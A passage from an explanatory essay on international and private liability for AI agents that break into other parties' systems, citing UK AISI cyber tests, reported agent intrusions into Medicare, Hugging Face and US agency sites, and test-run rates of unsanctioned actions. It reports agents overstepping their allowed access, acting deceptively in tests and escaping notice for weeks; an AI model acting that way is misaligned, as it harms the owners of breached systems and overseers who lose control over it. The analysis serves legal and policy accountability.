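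The United States would have a good defence against any claim about the same tests, even though American companies built both of the models that misbehaved, because AISI designed the tests and controlled the conditions. AISI called those conditions "deliberately permissive", according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The case shows that even a careful government can create risks by testing. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) reports that AISI later said it would introduce tighter network controls and monitoring designed to block unsanctioned activity. Other governments that run such tests will have trouble justifying weaker safeguards.

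### When a state's own AI acts by accident

Van Benthem considers a more serious version of this problem, in which a state uses an AI model to defend its networks and the model, unknown to the people who deployed it, carries out an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. She asks whether breaching the obligation to respect sovereignty requires intent or some other mental element, and looks for the answer in governments' published positions on cyberspace.

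If the obligation requires intent, a state could defend itself against almost any claim about an AI accident by showing that nobody meant it to happen. If it does not, a state could breach it despite having tested the model carefully, because the obligation prohibits any interference.

A state can bring a diligence claim over the act of a private company's AI agent, which it cannot do under the sovereignty rule, but the claim fails if the accused state took reasonable care. The sovereignty rule is relevant to a diligence claim only because it may be the source of the right that the agent's act was contrary to.

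If a government's own AI agent caused the intrusion, a victim could try both claims. Even if a court held that an unintended operation did not breach sovereignty, the victim could still argue that officials had carelessly let the model loose. Van Benthem notes that the incidents she lists have so far involved companies, or companies and governments, and that such incidents might involve relations between states in the "not-too-distant future". The British tests, which she does not discuss there, came close to doing so.

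### The argument about private liability

Public debate has mostly been about whether the companies are liable, not the countries that host them. Several American law professors interviewed by AFP about the attack on Hugging Face thought a negligence claim more likely to succeed than a prosecution (*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, The Straits Times). Gabriel Weil pointed out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in, but that for now the law treats an AI agent very differently. In December, Rossini still saw essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, 2026).

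This emphasis is understandable, because a company whose systems have been breached can sue another company in an ordinary court without having to persuade its government to act. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted companies to be accountable but said his own would not sue for now.

The private cases could still matter in disputes between states. If an American court held that a careful developer would have monitored its agents' internet use, another government could cite that as evidence of what American regulators should have required. Effective liability is also one way a state can make its companies take care. If victims abroad usually lose in American courts because nobody can prove intent, the United States has a weaker claim that its system is adequate.

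### The next intrusion

Ryan Calo, a professor interviewed by AFP, said that proving someone could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". He was talking about lawsuits against companies, but the reasoning also applies to governments. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The agents had entered the sites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, among others, so the US government had learned of the danger first-hand.

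Suppose that in 2027 an American laboratory's research agent breaks into New Zealand's tax system and stops refunds for a month. The United States could hardly say that nobody had foreseen that an agent given an innocent task might break into a system by itself. It would have to explain what it had done since 2026 to make laboratories monitor their agents and report intrusions. New Zealand would still need to establish that the duty covers software, but it would have a far stronger case than Australia had that the United States knew of the risk.

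The incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophes. Kwon described the Medicare intrusion as "not super-sophisticated", and getting files from an old statistics portal is little evidence of whether an agent could shut down a power grid, and no evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

Anthropic found three intrusions in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs. The figures differ so much partly because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. An insurer or a regulator could use figures like these to begin estimating how often agents break into other people's systems, but not to estimate the probability of a disaster, since none of these runs ended in one.

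The intrusions weaken one defence that a state might raise in a graver case, that it could rely on developers to notice when something had gone wrong. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare intrusion, and Australia did not find it at all. A blackout would be obvious immediately, but an agent that had copied the passwords to a power station might go unnoticed for just as long.
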